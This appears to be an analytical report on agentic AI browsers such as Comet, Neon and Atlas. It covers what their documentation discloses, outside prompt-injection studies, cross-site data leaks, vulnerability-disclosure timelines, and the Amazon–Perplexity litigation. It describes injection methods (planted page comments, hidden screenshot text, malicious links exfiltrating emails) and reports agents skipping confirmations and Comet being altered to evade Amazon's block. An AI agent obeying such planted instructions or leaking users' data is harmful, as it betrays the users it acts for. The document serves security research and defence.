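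A newer model is not always safer. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that work through an agent's stored memory, found that they succeeded 23 per cent of the time on average against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 60 per cent against the stronger GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 did better partly because it failed to carry out one of the attacks, which the researchers attributed to limited ability rather than better security. The pattern was reversed for Anthropic's models, with 63 per cent against the smaller Haiku and 30 per cent against Opus. Neon has a long-term memory and moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 during 2026. The results are a good reason to test Neon again after such a change, though they do not establish that the move made it less safe.

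Opera presents the variety of models as a safeguard, arguing that Neon processes prompts differently depending on the model, so an attacker cannot repeat an attack reliably. This is true of any single attack. An attack that works on only one of two models will succeed half as often if Neon uses each model half the time. But the user is also exposed to attacks that work on only the other model, and an attacker can write for the weaker one. The variety also weakens the case for relying on model cards, because each card covers only some of the models the user runs.

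### What the browser adds to the model

Even a reader who knew the exact model would not know how it behaves inside Neon. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Attacks succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6 per cent in Nanobot. Across all the models tested in OpenClaw, the most successful attacks came through "skills", sets of instructions that extend what the agent can do. For Sonnet 4.6 in Nanobot, attacks by email worked better.

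Neon's "Cards", which are similar to skills, are reusable instructions that users can write themselves or take from a community store. Neon adds them to the user's prompt. Opera says in its terms that it has no duty to screen users' contributions in advance, including "reusable prompt templates", though it may do so. In OpenClaw, attacks through skills succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for attacks through web pages, so testing Neon only with web pages could miss its weakest point.

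Opera has kept adding features to Neon since launch, including scheduled tasks and the extension builder it released in November 2026. The largest change came on 31 March 2026, when Opera let users connect outside AI systems to Neon through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI to other software. ChatGPT, Claude and OpenClaw were among the first systems that could connect.

A connected system works in the sites where the user is logged in. By default, Opera lets it list tabs, read pages and take screenshots, and the user must switch on clicking, typing and filling in forms. This default is sensible, but reading alone could be enough for a leak, because an outside system may have its own ways of sending data. In its press release, Opera (2026) emphasised authentication, which ensures that only authorised systems can connect but does not stop an authorised system from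 following instructions planted in a page.

When Neon is connected to an outside system, Opera no longer chooses the model, so it has no particular model card to refer to. The outside system's developer may never have tested it in Neon, and finding out how the two behave together requires testing the combination.

### The case for relying on the model's developer

The argument for relying on upstream documents is still strong, because much of an agent's resistance to injection comes from the model's training. In *ClawSafety*, the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and the next safest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 15 points, nearly twice the difference between the two frameworks. Anthropic also treated the model as central, citing improvements in Claude's robustness when it opened its Chrome extension to more subscribers. A browser maker helps its users by picking a well-tested model, and the model's card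 is reasonable evidence that it has done so.

Large developers also see more attacks. Willison, usually a critic of such defences, thought OpenAI had an advantage because it could monitor all its users for new attack patterns. A small browser maker has fewer users to learn from and cannot retrain a model it does not own. It would also make little sense for every browser maker to repeat OpenAI's tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because those tests need rare expertise and the results would probably change little for most browsers.

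A small company can still test its own part of the product. OpenAI's injection test for Operator had only 31 scenarios. A browser maker could run a set of that size with its default settings, count how often the injections succeed and how often the agent skips a confirmation, and publish both numbers with the model's version and the date. It would have to repeat the test when it changed models, as Opera did several times in a year with Neon, but a fixed set of scenarios is easy to run again.

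Opera's missing test results are also hard to explain by a lack of resources. The company trades on the Nasdaq and says hundreds of millions of people use its browsers. It had staff who could run hundreds of attacks and measure a success rate within hours of finding Brave's report.

A model's developer would also struggle to do this work for every browser. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested models on a single task, summarising a web page, because agents differ so much in their prompts, tools and defences. The researchers noted that these differences would also affect an agent's real behaviour. OpenAI could not know how often Neon skips a confirmation unless it or Opera tested Neon.

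### Smaller and open-source products

Users of smaller products have a different mixture of documents, and outsiders wrote many of the most informative ones.

**Browser Use** and **Skyvern** are open-source agents that can run on a choice of models. Anyone can inspect the code and test a fixed version, as *FP-Agent* (2026) did with Browser Use 0.9.2 and Skyvern 0.2.23. The AI Agent Index had found no safety evaluations for Browser Use, but by November 2026 outside researchers had tested both products. *Harness Matters* (2026) ran six agent set-ups on seven language models to separate the effect of the agent from that of the model, a kind of comparison that model cards leave out. The six set-ups included Browser Use twice, once reading pages as text and once as images, and two versions of Skyvern.

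**BrowserOS**, an open-source agentic browser, also gained a safeguard from outside researchers. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes tests in which agents broke the same-origin policy, and presents SOPGuard, a tool the researchers built into BrowserOS to enforce the policy. The paper reports that SOPGuard slowed the browser only slightly. A company that supplies only the model could not have added this protection, because it relies on the browser tracking which site each piece of data came from.

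**Brave** had published flaws in competitors' products by October 2025, before releasing an agent of its own. Its researchers were still working on how to bring one safely to the browser's 100 million users. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* called prompt injection a "systemic challenge" for all AI browsers. These posts informed the public about AI browsers in general, but they contained no tests of Brave's own agent.

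**Smart Window** is an AI feature from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The *Smart Window Terms of Use* warns that the feature "does not have judgment or specific expertise" and tells users to review its output. That advice works for a summary or draft, which the user can read before using it, but it would be much less useful for an agent like Neon's, which may send a message or accept terms before the user checks.

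## What users could learn before letting the agent act

Users need to know what an agent may do before they hand over a task, because reviewing its work after it has placed an order is too late.

Buying groceries is a fair test because several companies advertised it. Perplexity listed it among the chores people could delegate to Comet, according to the AI Agent Index. Google showed Mariner filling an Instacart basket. Atlas's agent could plan meals and add the ingredients to a shopping cart, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI Atlas*.

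Suppose a user is logged in to a supermarket's website and wants the agent to do the weekly shop. That user might ask:

- What can it read?
- When must it ask me?
- Where does my data go?
- Does the shop know it is software?
- Who bears the loss if something goes wrong?

The table summarizes the public answers to every question except the last. An asterisk marks an answer that people found by using the product or observing how it identified itself, rather than in the company's documents. "Probably" marks an answer inferred from where the browser ran.

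| Browser | What can it read? | When must it ask? | Where does the data go? | What does the shop see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Open pages, browsing history, logged-in sites | Before logins and purchases, since November 2025; Index annotators never saw it ask* | Screenshots go to Perplexity's servers | The user's home connection and a browser resembling Chrome* |
| Neon | Pages needed for the task, including logged-in sites | "Generally" before purchases and downloads; plan approval at the start* | Page content goes to Opera and to OpenAI or Google | An ordinary browser* |
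| Dia | Tabs, Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack | The user reviews emails, events and forms | The company's servers and cloud models | Probably the user's own connection |
| Mariner | Accounts such as email and Google Drive | Before some sensitive actions, as Google promised in December 2024 | Browsers on virtual machines, from May 2025 | Probably a data centre's connection, from May 2025 |
| Atlas | Logged-in sites, and browser memories if switched on | Before "many important actions"; pauses on some sensitive sites | OpenAI, which did not train on it by default | Probably the user's own connection |

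### What the agent can read

All five agents could reach at least some of the user's accounts. Even if the passwords never leave the computer, an agent that shares all of the browser's cookies and stored data is "basically the user" to a website, in the words of the technology blog Educated Guesswork.

Opera's help page included a question about how Neon handles "sensitive actions like payments or logins", but the answer covered only where passwords and card details stay. Someone using Neon to buy groceries would also want to know whether the agent stops before paying.

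When OpenAI launched Atlas, it did not explain whether the agent could use the browser's memories of sites the user had visited. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* confirmed that the agent could use these memories if the user had enabled them. Logged-out mode was more practical for groceries than for email, since many shops let visitors fill a basket before they log in.

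### Five levels of autonomy

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues rated how independently each agent works. They used a scale from earlier work by Feng and colleagues, which names each level after the user's role. Applied to groceries, the levels look roughly like this:

- Level 1, operator: the user makes the decisions, telling the agent to search for milk and then choosing a bottle.
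- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan the shop together and share the work.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads but asks for the user's preferences, such as which bread to buy if the usual one has sold out.
- Level 4, approver: the agent shops alone and stops only for certain decisions, such as payment.
- Level 5, observer: the agent shops and pays while the user watches.

Most agents operate across several levels of autonomy, and Staufer and colleagues caution that more autonomy is not necessarily better. The scale also does not measure security, so a level 3 agent that asks the user which bread to buy may still follow an instruction planted in a product review.

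The annotators placed Comet at level 4 to 5. Users could stop it at any time but had little chance to redirect it while it worked. According to the AI Agent Index entry, the annotators could not choose between the two levels because they had never seen a request for approval. The paper's case study makes the stronger claim that Comet "proceeds autonomously once initiated", but the entry supports only that no confirmation step appeared while the annotators were using it.

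Neon received a level 3. Its entry in the AI Agent Index records that the user must approve a plan before the agent starts and click a play button at some later steps. Opera's help page mentions only that Neon shows its planned steps and lets the user intervene, so a reader would not have learned from it that the agent waits for approval.

Approving a plan gives limited protection against prompt injection. The user approves it before the agent has read a shop's pages, so the plan cannot show what an instruction on one of those pages will make the agent do. A stop just before payment is more useful, because the user can then check the basket and the delivery address.

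### Confirmation steps on paper

Perplexity described a more cautious Comet than the one the annotators used. After the November 2025 update, users could give Comet one-time or ongoing permission to act, but it was still supposed to ask before logging in or making purchases. In *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls*, Holguin (2025) described a broader rule. Comet needed approval before clicking links or filling in forms, and the user's answer then applied for the rest of the task.

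If both descriptions are right, a grocery shopper would give permission once at the start and again at checkout, which corresponds to level 4. The Index's 31 December cut-off came after the update, so the annotators could have seen the new requests. But they may have tested an earlier version, given ongoing permission or never tried to buy anything. The entry does not list the version or tasks they tested, and Perplexity may have changed Comet again since. For now, the surest way to find out is to try a small order and see whether Comet stops.

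OpenAI described the Atlas agent as "trained to ask before taking many important actions", but the description TechSpot published did not list those actions. Watch Mode probably did not cover supermarkets, since OpenAI gave financial institutions as its example of a sensitive site. Users could add their own approval checkpoints in the settings, such as stopping before every checkout. However, the model presumably treated these as instructions, so they may have been less reliable than a rule in the browser's code.

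For comparison, Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* lists things the agent cannot do, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. A user shopping for groceries can tell from this list that they will have to place the order themselves.

### Where the data goes

Perplexity said at launch that Comet sent the company's servers only what a task required. A more concrete description came out of its legal dispute with Amazon. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, when a user asks Comet to find a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return. A screenshot of a checkout page would usually include the user's name, delivery address and basket, even if the password never left the computer.

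Neon mostly sends a page's structure and text instead, but these can contain the same details. Opera promised not to train models on users' data and said its contracts barred OpenAI and Google from doing so. It also described a memory feature that learns preferences such as where the user lives. That would help with a grocery delivery, but it creates another record of personal information.

Atlas users had to opt in before OpenAI could train on the pages they browsed. Deleting stored data was less straightforward. After OpenAI discontinued Atlas, it explained that deleting ChatGPT conversations did not delete the browser's memories or cookies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* also told users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas would delete them. Users would have benefited from this warning before they let the browser store memories of their shopping.

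### How a shop can recognise an agent

With each request, a browser sends a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser and its version. An agent can identify itself there, but software can send any text, so the string doesn't prove what sent the request.

Websites also see an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Requests from a home connection look like an ordinary customer's, while those from a data centre are more likely to look automated. An agent inside the user's own browser normally uses the home connection.

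A signed request is much harder to fake than a user-agent string. The developer signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against the developer's published public key. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that did this. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges that websites could use to verify them. Six explicitly combined Chrome-like strings with home or local connections. Comet sent the same string as Chrome, according to third-party accounts the annotators found.

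If a shop cannot recognise the agent, the agent's orders will look the same in the shop's records as orders the user placed. That could make a mistaken order harder to dispute. But a shop that can recognise the agent can also block it, even if the user wants to use it.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, gives the company's account of its dispute with Perplexity over Comet. In November 2024, Perplexity placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed, and it agreed to stop when Amazon objected. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet shopping on its site while presenting itself as Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Kaba alleged, Perplexity released a version that evaded the block.

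These accusations come from one side, although Ropes & Gray also report that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant. Perplexity called Amazon's position "a bully tactic to scare disruptive companies", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and its Californian equivalent. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). On that reasoning, customers could not let an agent into their own accounts if the shop objected.

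The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order within days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeals court's reasoning depended on its conclusion that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that this means a person. Comet's assistant was a tool, however advanced. Perplexity's servers sent it instructions, but the browser on the user's computer made every request to Amazon.

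The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

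The ruling leaves open whether a customer may authorise an agent against a shop's wishes. The court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it never reached the question of authorisation, as ZwillGen, another law firm, points out. The court also judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it sent the case back to the lower court.

Shops can still restrict agents through their terms of service, and the court expressly left Amazon free to do so. A customer who uses Comet may therefore break a shop's rules even though Perplexity has probably not broken the anti-hacking law.

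The result might also be different for an agent that runs on its developer's computers. Ropes & Gray advise AI companies that keeping the user's device as the point of contact carries less legal risk under that law. Perplexity's defence would have been weaker for Mariner, which worked in browsers on virtual machines from May 2025. This gives developers an incentive to run agents in the user's own browser, even though a successful prompt injection is more damaging there because the agent can also reach the user's other logged-in accounts.

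### Who bears the loss

The Ninth Circuit did not decide who would pay if the agent ordered 40 loaves instead of four, or if a planted instruction changed the delivery address. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm). The ruling treats the user as the person who accesses the shop, which may make it easier to hold the user responsible.

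In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision but warned that Perplexity might face other legal claims. Commenting on the post, law professor Eric Goldman asked how the decision affected Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could now sue them. He thought it would be bad if people had to check whether each site permitted their visit, but he also saw why the law might respect Amazon's clear wish to keep agents out.

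Opera was the clearest about who bears losses, telling Neon users on its help page that they were "solely responsible for all acts or omissions" while using the browser. Consumer law may limit how far Opera can enforce this, but users who read it know not to count on a refund from Opera.

Kaba wrote that Perplexity's terms for Comet gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Kaba is an opponent, so this summary is weak evidence of what the terms mean in practice, and Perplexity may collect less than they allow. OpenAI listed safeguards on its help page for Atlas's agent mode but did not mention who would pay for a mistake. Neither did Google DeepMind in the one-sentence safety section of Mariner's product page. The Browser Company expected Dia's users to catch errors by reviewing what the AI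 proposed.

### Knowing the size of a risk

Companies did warn users that something could go wrong. According to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025), Atlas users saw a message before using agent mode that there was "always some risk that attackers could successfully break our safeguards". Opera wrote that the risk of prompt injection "cannot be entirely reduced to zero". Both statements were honest and gave users a reason to be careful.

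The warnings would have been just as true of a very safe agent as of a dangerous one. If an agent orders someone's groceries every week for a year, and each order is independent, the chance of at least one order going badly wrong is about 0.5 per cent when the failure rate is one in 10,000, and about 41 per cent when it is one in 100. Many people would use the first agent but not the second.

Users also need to know how bad a failure could be, and the documents were more helpful there. Logged-out mode in Atlas, Neon's block on banking sites and Anthropic's ban on purchases all limit the possible damage, even if users don't know how often attacks succeed. Users can add their own limits, for example by shopping in a browser that is not signed in to their email.

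Users could learn far less from the documents about how often an agent fails. Users of Neon and Atlas had to interpret words such as "generally" and "many", whereas OpenAI had reported that Operator's model asked for confirmation 92 per cent of the time. At that rate, someone placing one order a week could expect the agent to skip confirmation about four times a year.

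## What outside researchers could and could not find out

Anyone who installs a closed browser can test it, even if its maker publishes nothing. During 2025 and 2026, academics and security firms built their own web pages, opened them in Comet, Atlas and other browsers, and watched what the agents did. Much of what the public knows about how these agents fail comes from that work. It was better at showing which failures were possible than how common they were, and one important study did not name the products that failed.

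### What a test from outside can establish

One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, whatever the company has said about its safeguards. Tests also show what an agent can access. For example, if an agent correctly describes the contents of another tab, it must have had access to them.

Auditors call this black-box testing because the tester chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not the workings in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats it as the minimum access an auditor needs. Such testing provides concrete evidence about the actual system and lets the auditor try situations that have not yet arisen in use. The paper adds that AI systems suit this method because a tester can easily query them repeatedly. Repeated testing is harder with a closed browser, where a person may have to run every test by hand and the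 company can change the model on its servers between tests.

A refusal proves much less than a successful attack. An agent that obeys a planted instruction half the time will refuse it three times in a row in one case out of eight. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that unusual failures are especially hard to find from outside. Suppose an agent fails in one task out of 1,000. If a million people each give it one task, about 1,000 of them will experience the failure, but a researcher who makes 150 attempts has only a 14 per cent chance of seeing it.

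Outside researchers cannot see the results of a company's internal tests, the failure rate across all its users, or the logs that might contain evidence that criminals have already used a flaw. They also cannot test a product until they have access to it. Trail of Bits could attack Comet before its launch only because Perplexity had hired the firm.

### Seven browsers in early 2026

In their study of the same-origin policy, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how much damage an attack could do once it had got past the model. They built nine simple test pages for this and did not try to write clever attacks.

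Most of the test pages say which animals a fictional Alice likes, with a different animal in each place where an agent might look. One page says that Alice likes cats and embeds a page from another site that says she likes horses. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice likes, and if the answer included horses, the agent had read the embedded site. They put other animals in a background tab, in a hidden part of a page and in text that appeared only to a visitor with a particular cookie. Other pages had text and password boxes. The tests exposed nobody's private data, and because the researchers published the pages, anyone with two web domains can repeat the work.

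The table gives the main results for each browser's agent.

| Browser | Reads content embedded from another site | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page asks | Reads a masked password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes |
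| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
| Brave | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Edge | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox | No | No | No | No | No |

Atlas had the most dangerous combination, because its agent read embedded content from other sites and also followed the test page's instructions. The researchers used this to demonstrate that a page could steal content from a site embedded in it, and that an embedded site could steal content from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying, because many adverts are embedded sites, while few websites with private information still let other sites embed them.

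The planted instructions in these demonstrations were simplified. In the basic obedience test, the user told the agent to do whatever the page asked, which an attacker cannot normally count on. OpenAI therefore had some basis for declining the report as incomplete. But OpenAI expected that nobody would fully solve prompt injection, so it had good reason to care what an attacker could reach after a successful injection.

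Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read embedded sites and type into pages, and only their models' refusal to follow the page's instructions prevented the same theft. The researchers also showed that an embedded site could get Claude for Chrome to alter the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed.

Brave, Edge and Firefox kept sites apart more strictly. Their agents did not read embedded content even when it came from the same site as the page, which the same-origin policy would have allowed. The agents also either could not type or refused to, so they were safer largely because they did less. Edge's Copilot, however, was the only agent that read tabs from different sites without asking. An attacker could plant an instruction to exploit this, but Copilot could not fill in a form to send the data away.

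### Limits of the Washington study

When an agent did not reveal content, the researchers could not always tell whether the browser had never passed it to the model or the model had received it and declined to use it. The difference matters because a cleverer attack may overcome a refusal but cannot make a model reveal text it never received.

The evidence was clearest for Firefox, which showed the user the exact text it sent to the model. That text contained nothing from the embedded site. For Edge, the researchers had to infer from Copilot's consistent answers that the model received no embedded content either. Atlas's ordinary sidebar sometimes included embedded content in early experiments but never in later ones, which suggests a change in the model's behaviour more than a barrier in the browser, though only OpenAI could have confirmed this.

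When an agent refused, the researchers repeated the attempt at least three times in fresh chats, which may be too few to find an occasional failure. The products also kept changing. Google gave Gemini the ability to act on pages in late January 2026, during the study, and the researchers had to update their results. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), another paper on securing these browsers, dates the general release of Anthropic's Chrome extension to that August in its reference list, so the Washington results describe an older version of the extension. The study did not cover Dia or Neon, and it left out Project Mariner because that tool was meant mainly for automation.

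Microsoft, which makes Edge, paid for part of the research through gifts. That is relevant when judging the paper's favourable rating of Edge, but the published tests are easy to check and the paper reports Edge's free access to tabs.

Towards the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven of Alice's animals from past chats and pages, so it had combined information from separate sites in its memory without any prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned that a fake banking page could leave a false phone number in that memory, and the agent might later give it to the user as the bank's own.

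The researchers gave users slightly different advice in different places. In the paper, they went "so far as to recommend that users avoid" agentic browsers, while on their web page they recommended caution. Kohlbrenner said in a University of Washington article, "Browser agents aren't ready for the public."

### How often private data crossed between sites

The Washington team did not measure how often such theft would succeed, but *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, a June 2026 paper by researchers at Duke, Stanford and UC Berkeley, did.

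In each run, the agent first did a task on a mock site containing private information, such as a bank, email account or pharmacy. It then did a harmless task on a mock version of a second site, such as Reddit or Google Forms, where the researchers had planted instructions to reveal what it had seen on the first. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second site, so partial leaks did not count.

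The researchers tested 50 pairs of sites, combining ten kinds of private site with five kinds of second site. They ran each pair 100 times on open-source agents but only three times on Comet and Atlas, because a person had to operate those. Across all the pairs, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66 per cent. Comet leaked it in 61 per cent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a similar share with GPT-5.4.

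These totals are fairly informative, but the results for single pairs are not. For example, Atlas leaked bank data to the imitation of Discord, a chat service, in one of three runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 90 per cent.

Most real sessions would be much safer than these runs, in which every second site contained an attack and the user had always just asked the agent to handle private data, so the totals are not failure rates for ordinary browsing. But the researchers tested Comet and Atlas only with attacks written by hand. Against the open-source agents, they also used an automated attacker that revised its text after each attempt. With that attacker, the rate at which BrowserOS, running on GPT-5.4, leaked bank data to Reddit rose from 27 to 65 per cent. A determined criminal might get similar gains against a closed browser, but the researchers could not test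 this without an enormous amount of manual work.

BrowserOS also moved data between sites without an attack. When a page had another site embedded in it and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the page in one of the page's text boxes, the agent copied the embedded site's private data into the box every time. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable, since the user asked for a summary of everything on the page, but few users would know that the page's owner could then read that data. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an attack.

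Outside researchers could examine BrowseSafe, one of Perplexity's defences, much more closely because Perplexity had released it. In their tests, BrowseSafe missed between 41 and 64 per cent of the pages with attacks, depending on the type of site, compared with about 16 per cent in Perplexity's own test. It also raised false alarms on 7 to 39 per cent of clean pages. These figures are not a failure rate for Comet, because the new attacks probably differed from those in BrowseSafe's training data and Comet has other defences. They suggest that a defence may perform worse on other people's test pages than on its developer's own.

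### A fix that needs access to the browser

The same researchers built SOPGuard and added it to BrowserOS to restore the separation between sites. It labels each piece of data with the site it came from. When the agent summarises or combines data, the new text inherits the labels of its sources. If the agent is about to write labelled data into a different site, the browser stops and asks the user. In the researchers' tests, SOPGuard reduced leaks to zero. Tasks took 2 to 6 per cent longer, and the agent completed about as many as before.

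SOPGuard still depends partly on the model it is meant to restrain, because the model identifies the sources of each new piece of text. Attacks on this step raised the leak rate only slightly, but the researchers accept that better attacks may be possible. SOPGuard also depends on the user reading the warning, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people overlooked warnings and grew tired of permission requests.

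In October 2026, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a more basic criticism in *SPIDES*, a project with several researchers from Microsoft. They argue that restoring the same-origin policy is not sufficient, because an agent can leak data within one site, for example by posting a user's account details in a public comment there. They also argue that it is not necessary, because many legitimate tasks cross between sites, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops in a note-taking app.

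The alternative from Zverev and colleagues tracks who may see each part of a page and whether the site's operator vouches for it. It hides untrusted and confidential text from the model until the model needs it. On a test network of 28 websites, they found that 53 to 73 per cent of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard and none against their own system. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model's output whenever it had read untrusted text, so the figures describe a worst case rather than what users would experience. The system requires website operators to label their pages, and it completed 67 to 86 per cent of ordinary tasks.

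Neither team could install its defence in Comet or Atlas. Open code also makes faults easier to diagnose. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues studied two open-source browsers and seven extensions, because the same analysis is considerably harder on closed browsers. In all nine, a website that had already broken into the part of the browser that displays pages could pass off its own instructions as the user's. BrowserOS changed its design after receiving their report, but the researchers found that a similar attack still worked and no longer required the initial break-in. With a closed browser, it would have been much harder to tell whether a redesign had removed the underlying fault.

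### How Perplexity handled reports about Comet

Brave found its first flaw in Comet 16 days after the launch. A comment planted on a web page could lead the assistant to expose the information an attacker needed to take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, published a dated record of what followed:

- 25 July 2025: Brave reported the flaw.
- 27 July: Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix.
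- 28 July: Brave tested the fix, found it incomplete and sent more details.
- 13 August: Brave tested again, and the flaw appeared to be gone.
- 20 August: Brave published its findings. It later added that Perplexity had still not fully fixed the problem, and reported it again.

Perplexity first replied quickly, but Brave could test the fix only by repeating its attack. From outside, a fix that blocks one version of an attack can look the same as one that blocks every version. Brave was also developing its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial interest in Comet's weaknesses. That is less of a concern because Brave provided a demonstration and a detailed timeline, with specific claims that Perplexity could have disputed.

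Readers learned less from Brave's second report on Comet, about instructions hidden in screenshots. Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. The timeline lists no fix or reply from Perplexity, and Willison noted that it was unclear whether the company had addressed the flaw. Brave could not be sure how Comet extracted the hidden text because the browser's code is closed.

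LayerX, a browser security company, found that a single malicious link could make Perplexity's Comet browser send out a user's emails and calendar entries. It reported this to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. According to LayerX, Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable".

After LayerX went public, Perplexity gave TIME a different explanation, reported in *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025). A spokesperson said that LayerX's report had been poorly worded and that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification. The spokesperson also said that Perplexity had "later identified the issue independently and patched it" and that nobody had exploited the flaw.

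Both accounts could be largely true. A badly written report can make a serious flaw hard to recognize, and the company may have later found the flaw independently. Outsiders cannot check this without the correspondence and the date of the patch, and they cannot check the claim that nobody exploited the flaw without Perplexity's logs. A customer who looked for a warning from Perplexity in September would not have found one, because the company had rejected the report.

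Comet's customers later learned from SquareX, another security company, that a hidden interface in the browser could run commands on their computers. SquareX, which had demonstrated an attack using the interface, wanted users at least to know about it and be able to switch it off, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*. Perplexity disputed how realistic the danger was. SquareX conceded that its demonstration needed some action by the user, but said that Comet had never asked SquareX's researchers for permission, SecurityWeek reported. Perplexity still issued a patch.

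Public reports may also have influenced other companies. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a post on Sahib's own website, Brave takes credit for several of Atlas's security measures. OpenAI would be better placed to confirm this.

### One report, seven companies

In the Washington study, seven companies received findings from the same tests at about the same time, so their responses can be usefully compared. Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the researchers, while OpenAI declined the report.

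The record is less clear for the other three, Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity, which the paper lists as not having replied. The team's web page, last updated on 15 April 2026, lists Firefox both among those that declined the report and among those that had not replied. According to the university's later article, Perplexity and OpenAI declined, while Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. The web page's listing of Firefox among those that declined is therefore probably a mistake for Perplexity, whose reply may have arrived after the researchers finished the paper.

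A company's reply, or lack of one, is weak evidence about the security of its product. Firefox had the most restricted agent in the study, and Mozilla did not answer. Google replied thoughtfully, but Chrome still met the conditions for a theft. Silence does leave users unable to tell whether the company disagrees, is working on a fix or has missed the email. Opera overlooked Brave's report on Neon for six days, and outsiders know this only because Opera admitted it.

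### The products that Trail of Bits did not name

In January 2026, a month before its account of the Comet audit, Trail of Bits also published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which describes successful attacks on several products. Some made the agent give false answers or add illegal websites to the user's browsing history. One silently signed the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information. Others revealed the user's location, the contents of a chat, data from sites where the user was logged in, and names and snippets from Instagram messages.

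The report does not name the browsers because, according to Trail of Bits, the affected companies had declined coordinated disclosure and the flaws affect agentic browsers in general.

Developers could still learn from the study how data can move between the agent, the websites, the model's servers and the wider internet, and which combinations of movements are dangerous. The firm recommended running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, at least in the short term. For the longer term, it proposed a simple extension of the same-origin policy. An agent that has read material from one site could send requests only to that site, and an agent that has read material from several could send none. This rule is stricter than SOPGuard, which lets the user approve a transfer, and it would rule out the laptop comparison that Zverev and colleagues want to allow.

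The study was much less useful to users. Someone who had installed Comet, Neon or Dia could not tell whether it applied to their browser, which versions were affected or whether an update had fixed anything, so they could not choose a safer product or switch off a particular feature while waiting for a patch. The report also mentions that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security updates, but users could not act on this without knowing which browsers those were.

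Other researchers could not repeat the attacks on the same versions or check later whether the companies had fixed the vulnerabilities. A survey such as *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which has a field for each product's known incidents, could not assign the findings to any product, so a browser in the study could have appeared to have a clean record.

There is a reasonable case for withholding the browsers' names. A company that will not cooperate may leave the flaws unfixed, and naming its product could direct criminals to people who have no patch to install. The claim that the flaws are widespread is a weaker reason, because the Washington team found large differences between browsers. Even if every browser had the same basic weakness, users would want to know which ones Trail of Bits had broken into.

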